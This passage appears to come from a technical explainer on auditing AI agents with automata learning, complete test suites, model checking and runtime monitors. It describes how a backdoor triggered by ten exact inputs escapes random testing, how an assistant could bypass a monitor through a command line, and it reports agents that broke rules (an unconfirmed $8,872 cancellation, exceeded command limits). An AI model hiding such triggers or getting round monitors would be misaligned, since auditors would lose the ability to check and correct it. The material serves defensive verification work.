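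Suppose a model of the assistant cancels an approval as soon as an unrelated message arrives. It correctly predicts that d1 can follow the history "a" but not the empty history. The true boundary between these two histories has five sequences of at most five symbols, and the model gets only d1 right, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 20%. The model also fails the compression test on the histories "a" and "a, n". The assistant is unlocked after both, but the model allows d1 only after "a".

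### Taxi routes in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "east". The true DFA has about 21 million states because the valid continuations depend on both the current intersection and the destination. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third from random walks, which made up the largest dataset at 91 million sequences.

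The table compares their scores on two existing tests and the new ones. The location probe is a linear classifier that predicts the current intersection from the transformer's activations.

| Training routes | Valid next turn | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
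| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The next-turn scores are rounded, and no transformer was perfect. The old and new tests differ mainly because the new ones look further ahead. When Vafa and colleagues limited continuations to a single turn, the random-walk transformer scored 100% on compression, but it scored 50% on full continuations. Probe results could also mislead auditors with internal access. A classifier could find the current location in the activations, but the transformers still allowed different routes from the same location depending on how it was reached.

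To see whether these errors matter in practice, Vafa and colleagues introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the transformer's turn with the valid turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, making sure that a route to the destination still existed. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route transformer's routes were valid. This fell to 66% when they replaced 1% of turns, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk transformer was much more robust, and 51% of its routes were still valid when they replaced three quarters of its turns.

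They also reconstructed the street map implied by each transformer's directions. The maps contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they added random errors to correct directions at the random-walk transformer's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the transformer's map.

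A model with a low compression score can still behave well. When Vafa and colleagues replaced half of the turns with random valid ones, 97% of the random-walk transformer's routes were still valid, although it had failed the compression test for half of the states. One possible reason is the threshold of 0.01. If a turn has a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after another, the pair of histories fails the test, although the transformer behaves almost the same after both. Dividing probabilities into cells causes the same problem at the borders. The detour test avoids this problem because the transformer always proposes its most likely turn.

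### Othello and seating puzzles

The new tests also distinguished between two transformers that other researchers had trained on the board game Othello. Both had done well on the older tests. The one trained on championship games scored 0% on compression and 27% on distinction recall, whereas the one trained on artificial games scored 98% and 100%. When random legal moves replaced 10% of their choices, the championship transformer completed 5% of games without an illegal move, and the other completed 97%. As with the taxi routes, training on varied data produced a better model of the rules than training on expert behaviour.

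Vafa and colleagues tested eight large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements still consistent with the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements determined the full arrangement, but it scored 21% on compression and 56% on distinction recall. According to the paper's text, no model scored above 40% on compression, but the highest score in its table is 53%, for Qwen 1.5 (110B).

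These language models are old, and the compression test was strict. For each state, the researchers tried up to five continuations after each of two sets of statements, and counted a single inconsistent answer as a failure. A model that normally recognised the states correctly but had a 16% chance of answering each question wrongly at random would score about 21%. The puzzle results are therefore weaker evidence of wrong classes than the taxi results, where a separate test showed the consequences.

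An auditor usually has no true DFA for comparison, and Vafa and colleagues leave that case to future work. The auditor could use the extracted automaton as the reference instead. For example, the faulty assistant carries out a third request after refusing two in a row. If the auditor has a two-state automaton for it, the empty history and d, d both lead to Locked, but the assistant refuses the next request after the empty history and carries it out after d, d. This pair therefore fails the compression test.

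The compression test gives every state the same weight, however rarely users reach it. This helps with rare states the automaton already has, but it doesn't help the auditor decide which of the many locked histories to compare. Most pairs would not reveal the fault.

### Checking a Markov chain against new runs

If an agent behaves randomly, the auditor has to compare probabilities instead of single outputs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes a procedure for this, TraceToChain, which builds a Markov chain from recorded runs and tests whether the chain is suitable.

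The program clusters the steps by repeatedly merging the two clusters whose merger increases variance the least. It chooses the number of clusters that maximises a standard measure of how well separated they are. Each cluster becomes a state in the chain, which also has two final states for success and failure. To estimate the transition probabilities, the program counts the recorded transitions and adds one to every count.

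TraceToChain tests whether the chain's first-order memory is enough by fitting a second model that also uses the previous state. The second model always fits the data at least as well, but it has more parameters, so the program compares the two using the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC):

Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁).

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log probabilities that the first-order and second-order models assign to the data, and k₁ and k₂ are the models' parameter counts. If Δ is negative, the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for extra parameters, and the program rejects the first-order chain.

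Suppose the assistant's logs contain 1,000 requests that follow an unrelated message. In half, the message before the unrelated one was an approval, and the assistant carried out the request. In the other half, it was a refused request, and the assistant refused again. A first-order chain with states a, n, d1 and d0 gives both outcomes the same probability after n. The second-order model distinguishes the two cases, which improves the log-probability by 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. It has 48 parameters instead of 12, so Δ is about −1,386 + 72 = −1,314, and the test rejects the first-order chain. But the test compares only first- and second-order memory, so it can miss a dependence on events further back.

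TraceToChain also checks how long successful runs take. The time at which a run first reaches a given state is called its *first-passage time*. Suppose a chain has one intermediate state, from which each step leads to success with probability 0.1, to failure with probability 0.05, and back to the same state otherwise. The probability of success within d steps is then

R(d) = (0.1/0.15) · (1 − 0.85^d),

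which is about 54% for ten steps and approaches 67% as d grows. For larger chains, a matrix formula gives the same quantity. The program compares the chain's distribution of success times with the recorded times using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It accepts the chain only if it passes both this test and the AIC test.

Both tests proved necessary. When the researchers generated 15 sets of runs from a process with second-order memory, the first-passage test rejected none and the AIC test rejected all. Because two processes can finish at the same times while doing things in a different order, success times cannot show whether an assistant waited for approval before deleting a file.

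For the final evaluation, the researchers simulated 400 runs of each of seven agent frameworks, fitted a chain to half of each framework's runs and tested it on the rest. The predicted and observed shares of runs that succeeded within a given number of steps never differed by more than 0.053, and the median of each framework's largest difference was 0.048. With only 200 test runs per framework, a share near one half has a standard error of about 0.035, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

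However, all the runs came from true Markov chains with some noise added. The experiment therefore shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but not that real agents behave like Markov chains. The researchers leave tests on real runs from the benchmarks SWE-bench and τ-bench to future work.

The estimates are also too imprecise to measure rare violations. In an analysis of chains based on published summaries of the same frameworks, the 95% intervals for transition probabilities had a median width of about 0.11. Adding one to every count gives a positive probability to transitions that never occurred. In a chain with five intermediate states, 1,000 visits to Locked with no unapproved deletion would still give an estimated probability of about 0.1% for the transition from Locked to a deletion state.

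### Complete test suites

If a system is deterministic and the auditor can put an upper bound on its number of classes, a finite set of tests can prove that the automaton agrees with it on all histories. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) calls a set of tests *k-complete* for an automaton if every system with at most k more states than the automaton either fails a test or is equivalent to the automaton. States that behave identically count as one, so the bound applies to Nerode classes, not internal states.

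The classic construction is the *W-method*, which M. P. Vasilevskii published in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978. Every test has three parts:

1. An access sequence that leads to a state of the automaton. There is one for each state.
2. Any sequence of at most k + 1 inputs.
3. A suffix from a set W that contains a distinguishing suffix for every pair of states.

For the assistant's two-state machine, the access sequences are the empty history and `a`, and W contains only `d`. With k = 0, the method needs five runs: `dd`, `nd`, `aad`, `add` and `and`. The other tests are prefixes of these runs. If the system has at most two classes and gives the expected outputs on all five runs, it matches the machine on every history.

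The faulty assistant passes all five runs. It has four classes, so the guarantee for k = 0 does not apply. With k = 1, the method needs 15 runs, and one of them, ddd, reveals the fault. This is slightly lucky, because the guarantee for k = 1 only covers systems with up to three classes.

#### Why the tests are sufficient

Suppose the automaton has n states and a system with at most n + k classes passes every test. For simplicity, we treat the system's classes as its states.

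The access sequences lead the system to at least n different states, because the suffixes in W produce different outputs after different access sequences. If the system has other states, some input from a state already reached must lead to at least one of them. The tests therefore reach every state of the system after at most k further inputs.

Each system state can be matched with the automaton state that the same sequence reaches. If two sequences lead to the same system state, the system gives the same outputs on W after both. Because the system passed the tests, the automaton also gives the same outputs on W after both, so both sequences must lead to the same automaton state. Each system state therefore matches exactly one automaton state. The tests also include one further input from every system state, followed by the suffixes in W. By the same argument, every transition leads to matching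 states and gives the same output, so the system and the automaton agree on every history.

The proof uses the limit on the number of classes only to show that the tests reach every state. It therefore also works for any system that passes the tests and whose states can all be reached by an access sequence followed by at most k inputs. With k = 2, the assistant's access sequences, each followed by up to two inputs, form 22 different histories, so the guarantee can cover a system with up to 22 classes. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) proves guarantees based on access sequences for several testing methods, including the W-method. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends such results to other kinds of automata. A fault is harder to find if many specific inputs have to come before it, so the depth of a system's states can matter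 more than the number of classes.

#### How fast the number of tests grows

For the assistant, the W-method needs 5 · 3^k runs. The table assumes that each run takes ten seconds.

| Extra states allowed | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 seconds |
| 2 | 45 | 7.5 minutes |
| 5 | 1,215 | 3.4 hours |
| 10 | 295,245 | 34 days |
| 20 | 17,433,922,005 | 5,500 years |

Most of the growth comes from the middle part of the tests. With an alphabet of three symbols and 20 extra states, there are 3^21, or about 10^10, middle sequences of the maximum length. An alphabet of 42 symbols, the size of the telecom customer-service agents' alphabet, gives 42^6, or about 5.5 × 10^9, such sequences with only five extra states. The auditor then has to combine each middle sequence with access sequences and suffixes.

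*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the general upper bound on the number of tests. For an automaton with n states and an alphabet of size |I|, the number grows at most in proportion to n² · |I|^(k+1). Better methods can reduce the number of tests for a given k, but they cannot avoid the exponential factor.

An auditor can also prove equivalence by running all histories up to a certain length. If the automaton has n states and the system has at most m classes, any disagreement appears within n + m − 1 inputs. The full length can be necessary. For example, the assistant that stores at most one approval has two classes, and a version that stores at most two has three. They first differ on a, a, d, d, which matches the bound of 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 inputs. With 20 extra states, however, the auditor would have to run 3^23 histories (about 9.4 × 10^10), more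 than five times as many as the W-method needs.

Like L*, all these methods require a reliable reset and a deterministic system. If outputs are random, the auditor has to repeat every test, and the result becomes a statistical estimate instead of a proof.

### No finite set of tests is enough without a bound

Edward F. Moore showed in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine if there is no limit on its number of states. For any finite set of tests, one can build a machine that passes them all and misbehaves later. One such machine consists of L + 1 copies of the automaton, where L is the length of the longest test. Each input moves the machine to the next copy until it reaches the last one, where it stays. The copies behave like the original, except that the last one gives a wrong output for some input. The machine reaches that copy only after L inputs, when every test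 has ended.

This machine has at most (L + 1) · n states. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) proves a stronger result, replacing L with the length of the shortest test that is not the beginning of another test. For the five tests in the k = 0 suite, this length is 2, so some faulty system with at most (2 + 1) · 2 = 6 states passes them all. The faulty assistant, which has four states, is one such system.

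Moore's argument applies to an auditor with query access. Even full access to the weights does not always help, because equivalence is undecidable for recurrent networks with exact arithmetic.

#### A fault that needs ten exact inputs

A backdoor can behave like the machine in Moore's argument. Suppose the assistant follows the approval rule unless its first ten inputs are exactly n, d, n, n, d, d, n, d, n, d, in which case it carries out the final request without approval. It only has to track how much of the sequence it has received so far. This assistant has 12 classes, ten more than the correct one.

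Only one of the 3^10 = 59,049 histories of ten inputs triggers the fault. Suppose the auditor tests 369 random histories of this length, the number that the sampling rule gave earlier for the first equivalence query. The chance of missing the fault is

(1 − 1/59,049)^369 ≈ 99.4%.

This does not contradict the sampling guarantee, since the assistant misbehaves on 0.0017% of the histories, far less than the permitted 1%. The auditor would need about 177,000 random histories for a 95% chance of finding the fault. Running each of the 59,049 histories once would certainly find it, but an auditor who tested only histories of up to nine inputs would always miss it.

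Longer tests help if the same ten inputs trigger the fault anywhere in a conversation. A history of 100 inputs has 91 places where the sequence could start, so 369 random histories of this length would miss the fault only about 57% of the time. A larger alphabet makes the fault harder to find. With 42 symbols, there are about 1.7 × 10^16 sequences of ten, too many for either random sampling or a complete list of tests to be practical.

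### Better bounds and narrower claims

One response to Moore's argument is to use internal access to bound the number of classes. Huang and Peleska (2026), in *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, do this for systems whose source code can be analysed. They assume that program analysis can provide an upper limit on the number of distinguishable states, as well as every branch condition and every function the program uses to calculate outputs. Complete test suites can then answer the equivalence queries of an algorithm such as L*.

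The same information can justify an alphabet abstraction, even if there are infinitely many inputs. In one of Huang and Peleska's examples, the input is any integer, and the program's conditions depend on whether it is positive, whether it is even and whether it lies between −10 and 10. They show that four values, −11, −2, 7 and 14, are enough to represent all integers in the tests. They choose the values so that every possible overlap between two conditions contains at least one value, and so that output functions that differ on an overlap also differ on one of the chosen values there.

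This approach could work for an assistant if ordinary code, rather than the language model, decides whether a deletion is allowed. For example, the code might store a yes-or-no value showing whether an approval is available and block every deletion when the value is "no". But if the language model makes the decision, the source code does not contain the conditions for allowing a deletion. The remaining bounds on the number of states come from the model's memory size and are far too large for complete testing. An auditor could instead assume that the model has at most ten extra states, but any proof that it matches the automaton would then depend on that assumption.

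Testing a single requirement instead of the whole automaton can also reduce the work. In *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines*, Huang and Peleska (2021) tried this on a model of an aircraft cabin controller with 24 states and nine inputs. One requirement is that if the cabin loses pressure, the controller must switch on the "fasten seat belt" signs and switch off the "return to seat" signs. A broader requirement also covers excessive altitude and the pilots' manual switch. The table shows how many tests each requirement needs.

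| Extra states allowed | Full equivalence | Pressure loss only | Broader requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 518 | 193 | 337 |
| 1 | 4,069 | 1,737 | 3,035 |
| 2 | 35,325 | 15,633 | 27,327 |

Testing a single requirement takes 23% to 63% fewer tests than testing full equivalence. If the controller passes, it satisfies the requirement, provided it has no more extra states than assumed. A failure shows only that the controller differs from the model, and the difference may be unrelated to the requirement. For the assistant, an auditor could use this approach to check only the outputs for requests in locked states. However, the number of tests for the requirements still grows about ninefold with each extra state.

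An auditor can also limit the claim to typical use, which requires no bound on the number of classes. For example, if they draw 30,000 conversations at random from real use and find no unapproved deletion, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 10,000 such conversations contains one. The claim holds whether the system's outputs are random or deterministic, but only while users keep behaving in the same way. It does not cover someone who knows the ten inputs and sends them deliberately.

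## Checking and monitoring safety rules with the automaton

Once an auditor has an automaton for the file-deleting assistant, a program can search it for any path that breaks the approval rule, which is called *model checking*. The correct assistant's table was small enough to check by reading its six cells. For larger automata, the usual procedure is to write the rule as a second automaton, run the two in step and look for a path that ends in a violation.

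### The rule as a second automaton

The rule automaton reads a record of events in the alphabet a, n, d1 and d0, where d1 is a request the assistant carried out and d0 is one it refused. Two of its three states show whether an approval is available, and the third is a violation state that it never leaves.

| Rule state | a | n | d0 | d1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval (start) | Approval available | No approval | No approval | Violation |
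| Approval available | Approval available | Approval available | Approval available | No approval |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

Take the four-state automaton that L* learned for the faulty assistant, which carries out a third request after refusing two in a row. The program follows pairs of states, one from each automaton. For each input, the assistant's automaton gives the output, and the input and output together determine the event for the rule automaton. Starting from the two start states, the program finds this path:

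1. On d, the assistant refuses. The event is d0, and the pair is now "Locked, one refusal" and "No approval".
2. On a second d, the assistant refuses again, and the pair becomes "Locked, two refusals" and "No approval".
3. On a third d, the assistant deletes a file. The event is d1, and the rule automaton moves to Violation.

If the program tries shorter paths before longer ones, the violation it finds, d, d, d, is a shortest one in the automaton. There are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, but the search can reach only four of them without a violation, so it examines at most 12 transitions. For the correct assistant, the search reaches two pairs, examines six transitions and finds no violation, which rules out violations in histories of any length.

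The loops in the automaton show that the error can occur in many different conversations, and more than once in the same one. An unrelated message keeps the automaton in its start state, and an approval followed by a deletion leads back to it, so either can occur any number of times before d, d, d. The third request also leads back to the start state, so six requests in a row without an approval delete two files.

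### What a violation and a pass prove

A violation in the automaton is only a prediction about the system. To test it, the auditor has to reset the real assistant, send d, d, d and observe the third output. If the assistant deletes a file, the auditor has proved a violation, even if the rest of the automaton is inaccurate. If it refuses, the alarm was false, and d, d, d is a counterexample that L* can use to correct the automaton. When outputs are random, one replay is not enough. If the assistant deletes the file with probability 2%, the auditor needs 149 replays for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion.

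A pass is harder to transfer from the automaton to the system. The first automaton that L* proposed for the faulty assistant had two states and satisfied the rule, although the assistant breaks it. A pass proves that the system obeys the rule only if the automaton is exact or an over-approximation. In both cases, the automaton can produce every record that the system can, and a pass means that none of the automaton's records breaks the rule.

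An over-approximation can cause false alarms. For example, an automaton that merges histories by their last activity would cause one with n, d1 for the correct assistant. An automaton built from logs covers only the recorded behaviour, so a pass would not rule out a deletion that was never logged.

Without a bound on the system's hidden states, the auditor usually has only a fidelity estimate, but can still use it to bound the violation rate. Suppose the automaton satisfies the rule and gives the same outputs as the system throughout at least 99% of conversations from some distribution. The two must differ in every conversation where the system breaks the rule, so at most 1% of conversations from that distribution contain a violation.

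### Black-box checking

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, proposed checking the rule while learning is still in progress. They assume that the system is deterministic, that the tester can reset it and knows its input alphabet, and that it has at most n states. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) sets out the method as a loop that starts from an empty automaton:

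1. Check the current automaton against the rule.
2. If a path breaks the rule, replay it on the system. If the system breaks the rule too, report the error and stop. Otherwise, use the path to improve the automaton and return to step 1.
3. If no path breaks the rule, test whether the automaton matches the system, allowing for one more state each time the tests find no difference. If they do find one, use it to improve the automaton and return to step 1.
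4. Accept the system once the tests allow for n states and still find no difference.

Checking the automaton before it is finished can save many tests. With the simpler fault, the assistant needs only a single approval and then deletes on every later request. L* proposes its first automaton after 21 queries. In this automaton a deletion leads from Unlocked back to Unlocked, so the model checker immediately finds the violation a, d, d. An auditor who waited for a finished automaton would first have to test whether this one matches the system, which takes 369 random histories under the sampling rule used earlier. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues point out in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) that the large majority of applications run the model checker only at the end.

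The method also covers rules that require something to happen eventually, such as the assistant answering every request. A violation of such a rule is an infinite run, which a finite automaton represents as a path followed by a loop. If the system has at most n states, an auditor can confirm the violation by replaying the path and then the loop n + 1 times. The system must have been in the same state at the start of two of the repetitions, so it can repeat the behaviour between them for ever.

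Peled and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of steps needed to establish a pass grows at least in proportion to p^(n−1), where p is the number of input symbols. Their proof uses *combination locks*, automata that advance by one state on each correct input and return to the start on any other. If a tester stops before trying every sequence of n − 1 inputs, the system could be a lock that opens on one of the untried sequences. With three symbols and n = 12, there are 177,147 sequences to try.

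Peled and colleagues suggest that the bound n should reflect the part of the system's control structure that matters for the rule, because much of a large system may be irrelevant to it. They add that a tester without a bound can still run the method for as long as time and memory allow, but the strength of the result then depends on the time spent.

### Property-directed verification of recurrent networks

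Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to networks that accept or reject sequences. They check whether the rule permits every sequence the network accepts, but don't require the network to accept every permitted sequence. A finite automaton can therefore express part of a requirement even when the whole is too complex for it. For instance, no finite automaton can accept exactly the valid XML documents, but one can require that every opening tag from a fixed list is eventually followed by a matching closing tag.

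L* proposes an automaton that accepts a set H. If H contains a sequence outside A, they run the network on that sequence, which yields either a real error or a counterexample for L*. If H is contained in A, they draw random sequences and look for any that the network accepts and H does not contain. They can ignore sequences that H contains and the network rejects, because a rejected sequence cannot violate the rule. If they find none that the network accepts outside H, they conclude that R is contained in H, and therefore in A. The evidence that R is contained in H is only statistical.

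Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The first, direct statistical testing, draws random sequences and checks the network's answer to each against the rule. The second extracts an automaton and then checks it. Their method found errors faster than both, and it often found loops that generate a family of errors from a single one.

Learning can find a violation with far fewer queries than random testing. Suppose that ten exact inputs at the start of a conversation make the assistant delete a file without approval, as in the backdoor described earlier, but that the assistant gives a different reply after each correct input. L* uses these replies to recognise each new state and reaches the deletion after about a hundred queries. Random testing does not use the replies, so it still needs about 177,000 histories. If the replies reveal nothing until the deletion,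 as in the original backdoor, L* loses this advantage.

Learning offers no such advantage when the system passes. If 299 random sequences contain no violation, the auditor can already conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate under that distribution is below 1%. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use a larger sample, ln(2/ε)/(2γ²), and state that the error rate is below ε with probability at least 1 − γ. They seem to have swapped the two parameters, because the inequality they cite gives an error of at most γ with probability at least 1 − ε. For a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, the corrected formula gives 18,445 sequences, which is far more than necessary because the test stops at the first violation.

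Hong and colleagues follow the same pattern with register automata. Their program checks exactly whether a small change to an input can alter the automaton's answer. If it can, they run the network on the changed input and report an error only if the network's answer changes too. When the program shows that no small change alters the automaton's answer, the guarantee for the network is again statistical.

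### Boundary tests for conversational agents

L* needs exact queries with repeatable answers, which a conversational agent rarely gives. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, AgentEval, that builds a rougher model and uses it only to choose tests. AgentEval typically begins with 12 exploratory conversations of at most six exchanges each. A language model labels every reply with an activity, such as "request confirmation". AgentEval then merges points in the conversations that have the same last activity, as Cho and colleagues do, so each activity becomes one node of a graph. For an airline's booking agent, the graph had 46 activities and 54 transitions.

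For each node, a language model writes tests that replay a conversation up to that node and then change one step. In a test of the file-deleting assistant, the user might withdraw the request just as the assistant asks for approval. Another language model reads the resulting conversation and decides whether the agent passed. In one test, the airline agent cancelled a booking worth $8,872 without asking for confirmation, so the withdrawal planned for the user's next message came too late.

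Lin and colleagues tested four customer-service agents five times each. A separate language model with access to the agents' source code judged 81 of the failed boundary tests to be real faults, and the researchers confirmed 43 of them by hand. Tests that started from random points in the recorded conversations, without the graph, produced 39 confirmed faults. The graph's advantage was clearer in the variety of the tests. With at most 50 tests per agent, the graph-based tests covered 38.8 to 46.0 different boundaries on average, compared with 28.0 to 36.2 for tests from random starting points.

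The graph cannot serve as the rule, because it comes from the agent's own behaviour. If an assistant always deletes files without asking, the graph will show this as the normal route. The judge can also miss faults because it is given only the conversation. It would pass an assistant that deleted a file and never mentioned it. When Lin and colleagues planted faults in the agents' instructions, the tests exposed 28 of 32 on average, but only 17 of 29 planted in the agents' tools.

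### The smallest monitor for a rule

During deployment, a program called a monitor can enforce the approval rule without a model of the assistant. The monitor reads each message, tracks whether an approval is available and blocks any deletion that lacks one. It needs only the first two states of the rule automaton, because blocking keeps the system out of the third. The monitor works the same way whether the assistant has two classes or 2^4096, because it observes the assistant's actions and doesn't have to predict them.

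The Myhill-Nerode theorem also gives the size of the smallest monitor. Two records belong to the same class if the rule permits the same continuations after both, and the monitor needs one state for each class of permitted records. When approvals accumulate, the monitor therefore needs as many states as the assistant itself, which is K + 1 if approvals are capped at K and infinitely many if they are not.

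Heng (2026) similarly argues in *Global Coherence* that the *harness*, the software that supplies a model's context and executes its tool calls, needs to keep only the part of the history that changes which future actions are valid. In one experiment, a team of agents shared a limit of 20 command runs. The team exceeded the limit in all five trials, and in four out of five when the agents could see the running total. When the harness blocked the 21st command, no team exceeded the limit. Such a monitor needs 21 states, one for each number of runs remaining from 0 to 20, however complicated the agents are.

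A monitor with too few states has to make mistakes. Heng proves that a decision-maker can always choose a valid action if and only if, for each group of situations that look the same to it, some action is valid in all of them. A monitor with one state could enforce the approval rule only by blocking every deletion, including approved ones.

The monitor's guarantee holds only if the monitor detects every deletion and labels every message correctly. An assistant that can also delete files through a command line could bypass the monitor.

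### Judging an action by the state before it

A checker that sees only the proposed action is a monitor with one state. Cong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRiskBench*, measured how much such a checker misses, using 100 pairs of business-agent runs that they wrote. Both runs in a pair end with the same action, but earlier steps make it a violation in only one. For example, an agent publishes a promotional update that requires a review, but the review was completed in only one run.

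A language model given only the final action and the company's policy detected 9% of the violations. When it was also given the earlier steps and the relevant records, and had to reconstruct facts such as whether an approval existed, it detected 96% of the violations and correctly allowed 94% of the harmless runs. With four other language models, detection ranged from 7% to 13% for the final action alone and from 88% to 97% with the reconstructed state.

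The gap is large partly because Cong and colleagues chose cases in which no single action reveals the violation. They acknowledge that the difficulty is therefore a property of the benchmark. Their comparison of existing safeguards adds some independent evidence. A rule-based checker that read the earlier steps without explicitly reconstructing the state failed to stop 92% of the violations. GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about the run, failed to stop 39%. Access to the history was therefore not enough, although these safeguards also differ in other ways.

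If the labels are right, the two-state monitor for the approval rule reconstructs the relevant state exactly. A language model is more useful when the state includes something harder to label, such as whether a draft email contains confidential prices.

### Predicting violations before they happen

Blocking the final step works for a deletion but not for a car that can no longer avoid a collision. ProbGuard, by Wang and colleagues, therefore estimates the probability of a future violation and intervenes earlier. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The developer chooses yes-or-no conditions, called *predicates*, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state, so three predicates give at most eight states.

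ProbGuard learns a Markov chain over these states from recorded runs. If n_i recorded transitions leave state i, n_ij of them lead to state j, and k_i next states are possible, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is

(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i).

Like TraceToChain, ProbGuard adds one to each count, but only for possible transitions. A model checker then calculates P_safe, the probability that a run from the current state never becomes unsafe. If P_safe falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes, so a higher threshold makes it stricter. In the stove example, P_safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

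Some rules set a deadline, such as stopping within 100 time steps of seeing a yellow light at a stop line. ProbGuard represents the deadline as a countdown automaton with 103 states and combines this automaton with the Markov chain, much as the rule automaton was combined with the assistant's automaton.

An auditor checking a "never" rule on a long-running agent should calculate P_safe over a fixed number of steps, which ProbGuard also allows. Without a limit, P_safe can be zero even if the agent never broke the rule in the recorded data. For example, if the file-deleting assistant refused all 1,000 recorded requests made without an approval, the added count still gives each new one a violation probability of about 0.1%. P_safe is then about 90% over 100 such requests, and zero if the requests can continue forever.

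#### How many runs the estimate needs

The PAC analysis asks how many runs are enough to make the estimated P_safe differ from the true value by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the version that adds one to every count, the required number of visits to each state grows roughly in proportion to

(B² / ε²) · ln(2|S| / δ),

where |S| is the number of states and B measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities can grow over a long run. States whose next step is almost certain need fewer visits.

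With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks required between 530 and about 100,000 runs. In the driving tasks, the state rarely changes, and B was between 10^7 and 10^8, which made the requirement impractical. Wang and colleagues therefore used the raw frequencies for the driving tasks, without adding one. This reduced the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 runs, but it also narrowed the guarantee and gave transitions absent from the data a probability of zero. They acknowledge that the results below have no PAC guarantee, because their experiments used only 30 runs per scenario or task.

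Even with enough runs, the estimated probabilities can be wrong if predicates are missing, because the analysis assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that the only predicate for the faulty assistant is whether an approval is available. With random inputs, the assistant carries out about one in 13 unapproved requests, so the chain gives every such request a violation probability of about 8%, however many runs are used. The true probability is 0% for the first two unapproved requests in a row and 100% for the third.

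#### Results for driving and household tasks

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on the Apollo driving software, which combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and does not use a language model. The table shows the average number of seconds from the first warning to the violation.

| Rule in the scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
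| Stop at a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Avoid collisions | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Stop at a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop at a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Avoid collisions | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *False alarms in safe runs* | *0%* | *75%* | *100%* |

At θ = 0.3, there were no false alarms and the warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead. But in three of the seven scenarios, they came less than a second ahead. One warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead, less than the 0.1 seconds ProbGuard needs for its calculation. The longer warnings at θ = 0.7 are of little use, because ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe run at that threshold.

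The household agent used the language model GPT-4o-mini. ProbGuard either stopped the task or added a warning to the prompt so that the agent could reconsider.

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
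| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Stopping at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but kept only 17.5% of the original task completion. Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour more, and kept more task completion, than stopping at θ = 0.5.

#### When the intervention changes the behaviour

The chain describes how the agent behaved without ProbGuard. If ProbGuard stops the run, nothing further needs predicting. After a warning, however, the agent continues with a different prompt, and the old probabilities may no longer apply. The agent might now ask for approval before every deletion, or start using a tool that the predicates do not cover. The PAC analysis does not extend to this new behaviour.

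Refitting the chain to runs with warnings can make ProbGuard stop giving warnings that are still needed. Suppose the assistant's P_safe is 0.86 without warnings and 0.98 with them, and the warning threshold θ is 0.9. The refitted chain gives a P_safe of 0.98, so ProbGuard stops giving warnings and the true probability falls back to 0.86. The developer could avoid this cycle by making "the agent has received a warning" one of the predicates, or by using a Markov decision process in which warning the agent is an action. ProbGuard's chain stays fixed during deployment, and Wang and colleagues leave updating it to future work.

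Wang and colleagues measured the figures for household tasks with the interventions switched on, so those figures do not depend on the chain remaining accurate. An auditor should likewise test the agent and monitor together.

### Audits of deployed systems

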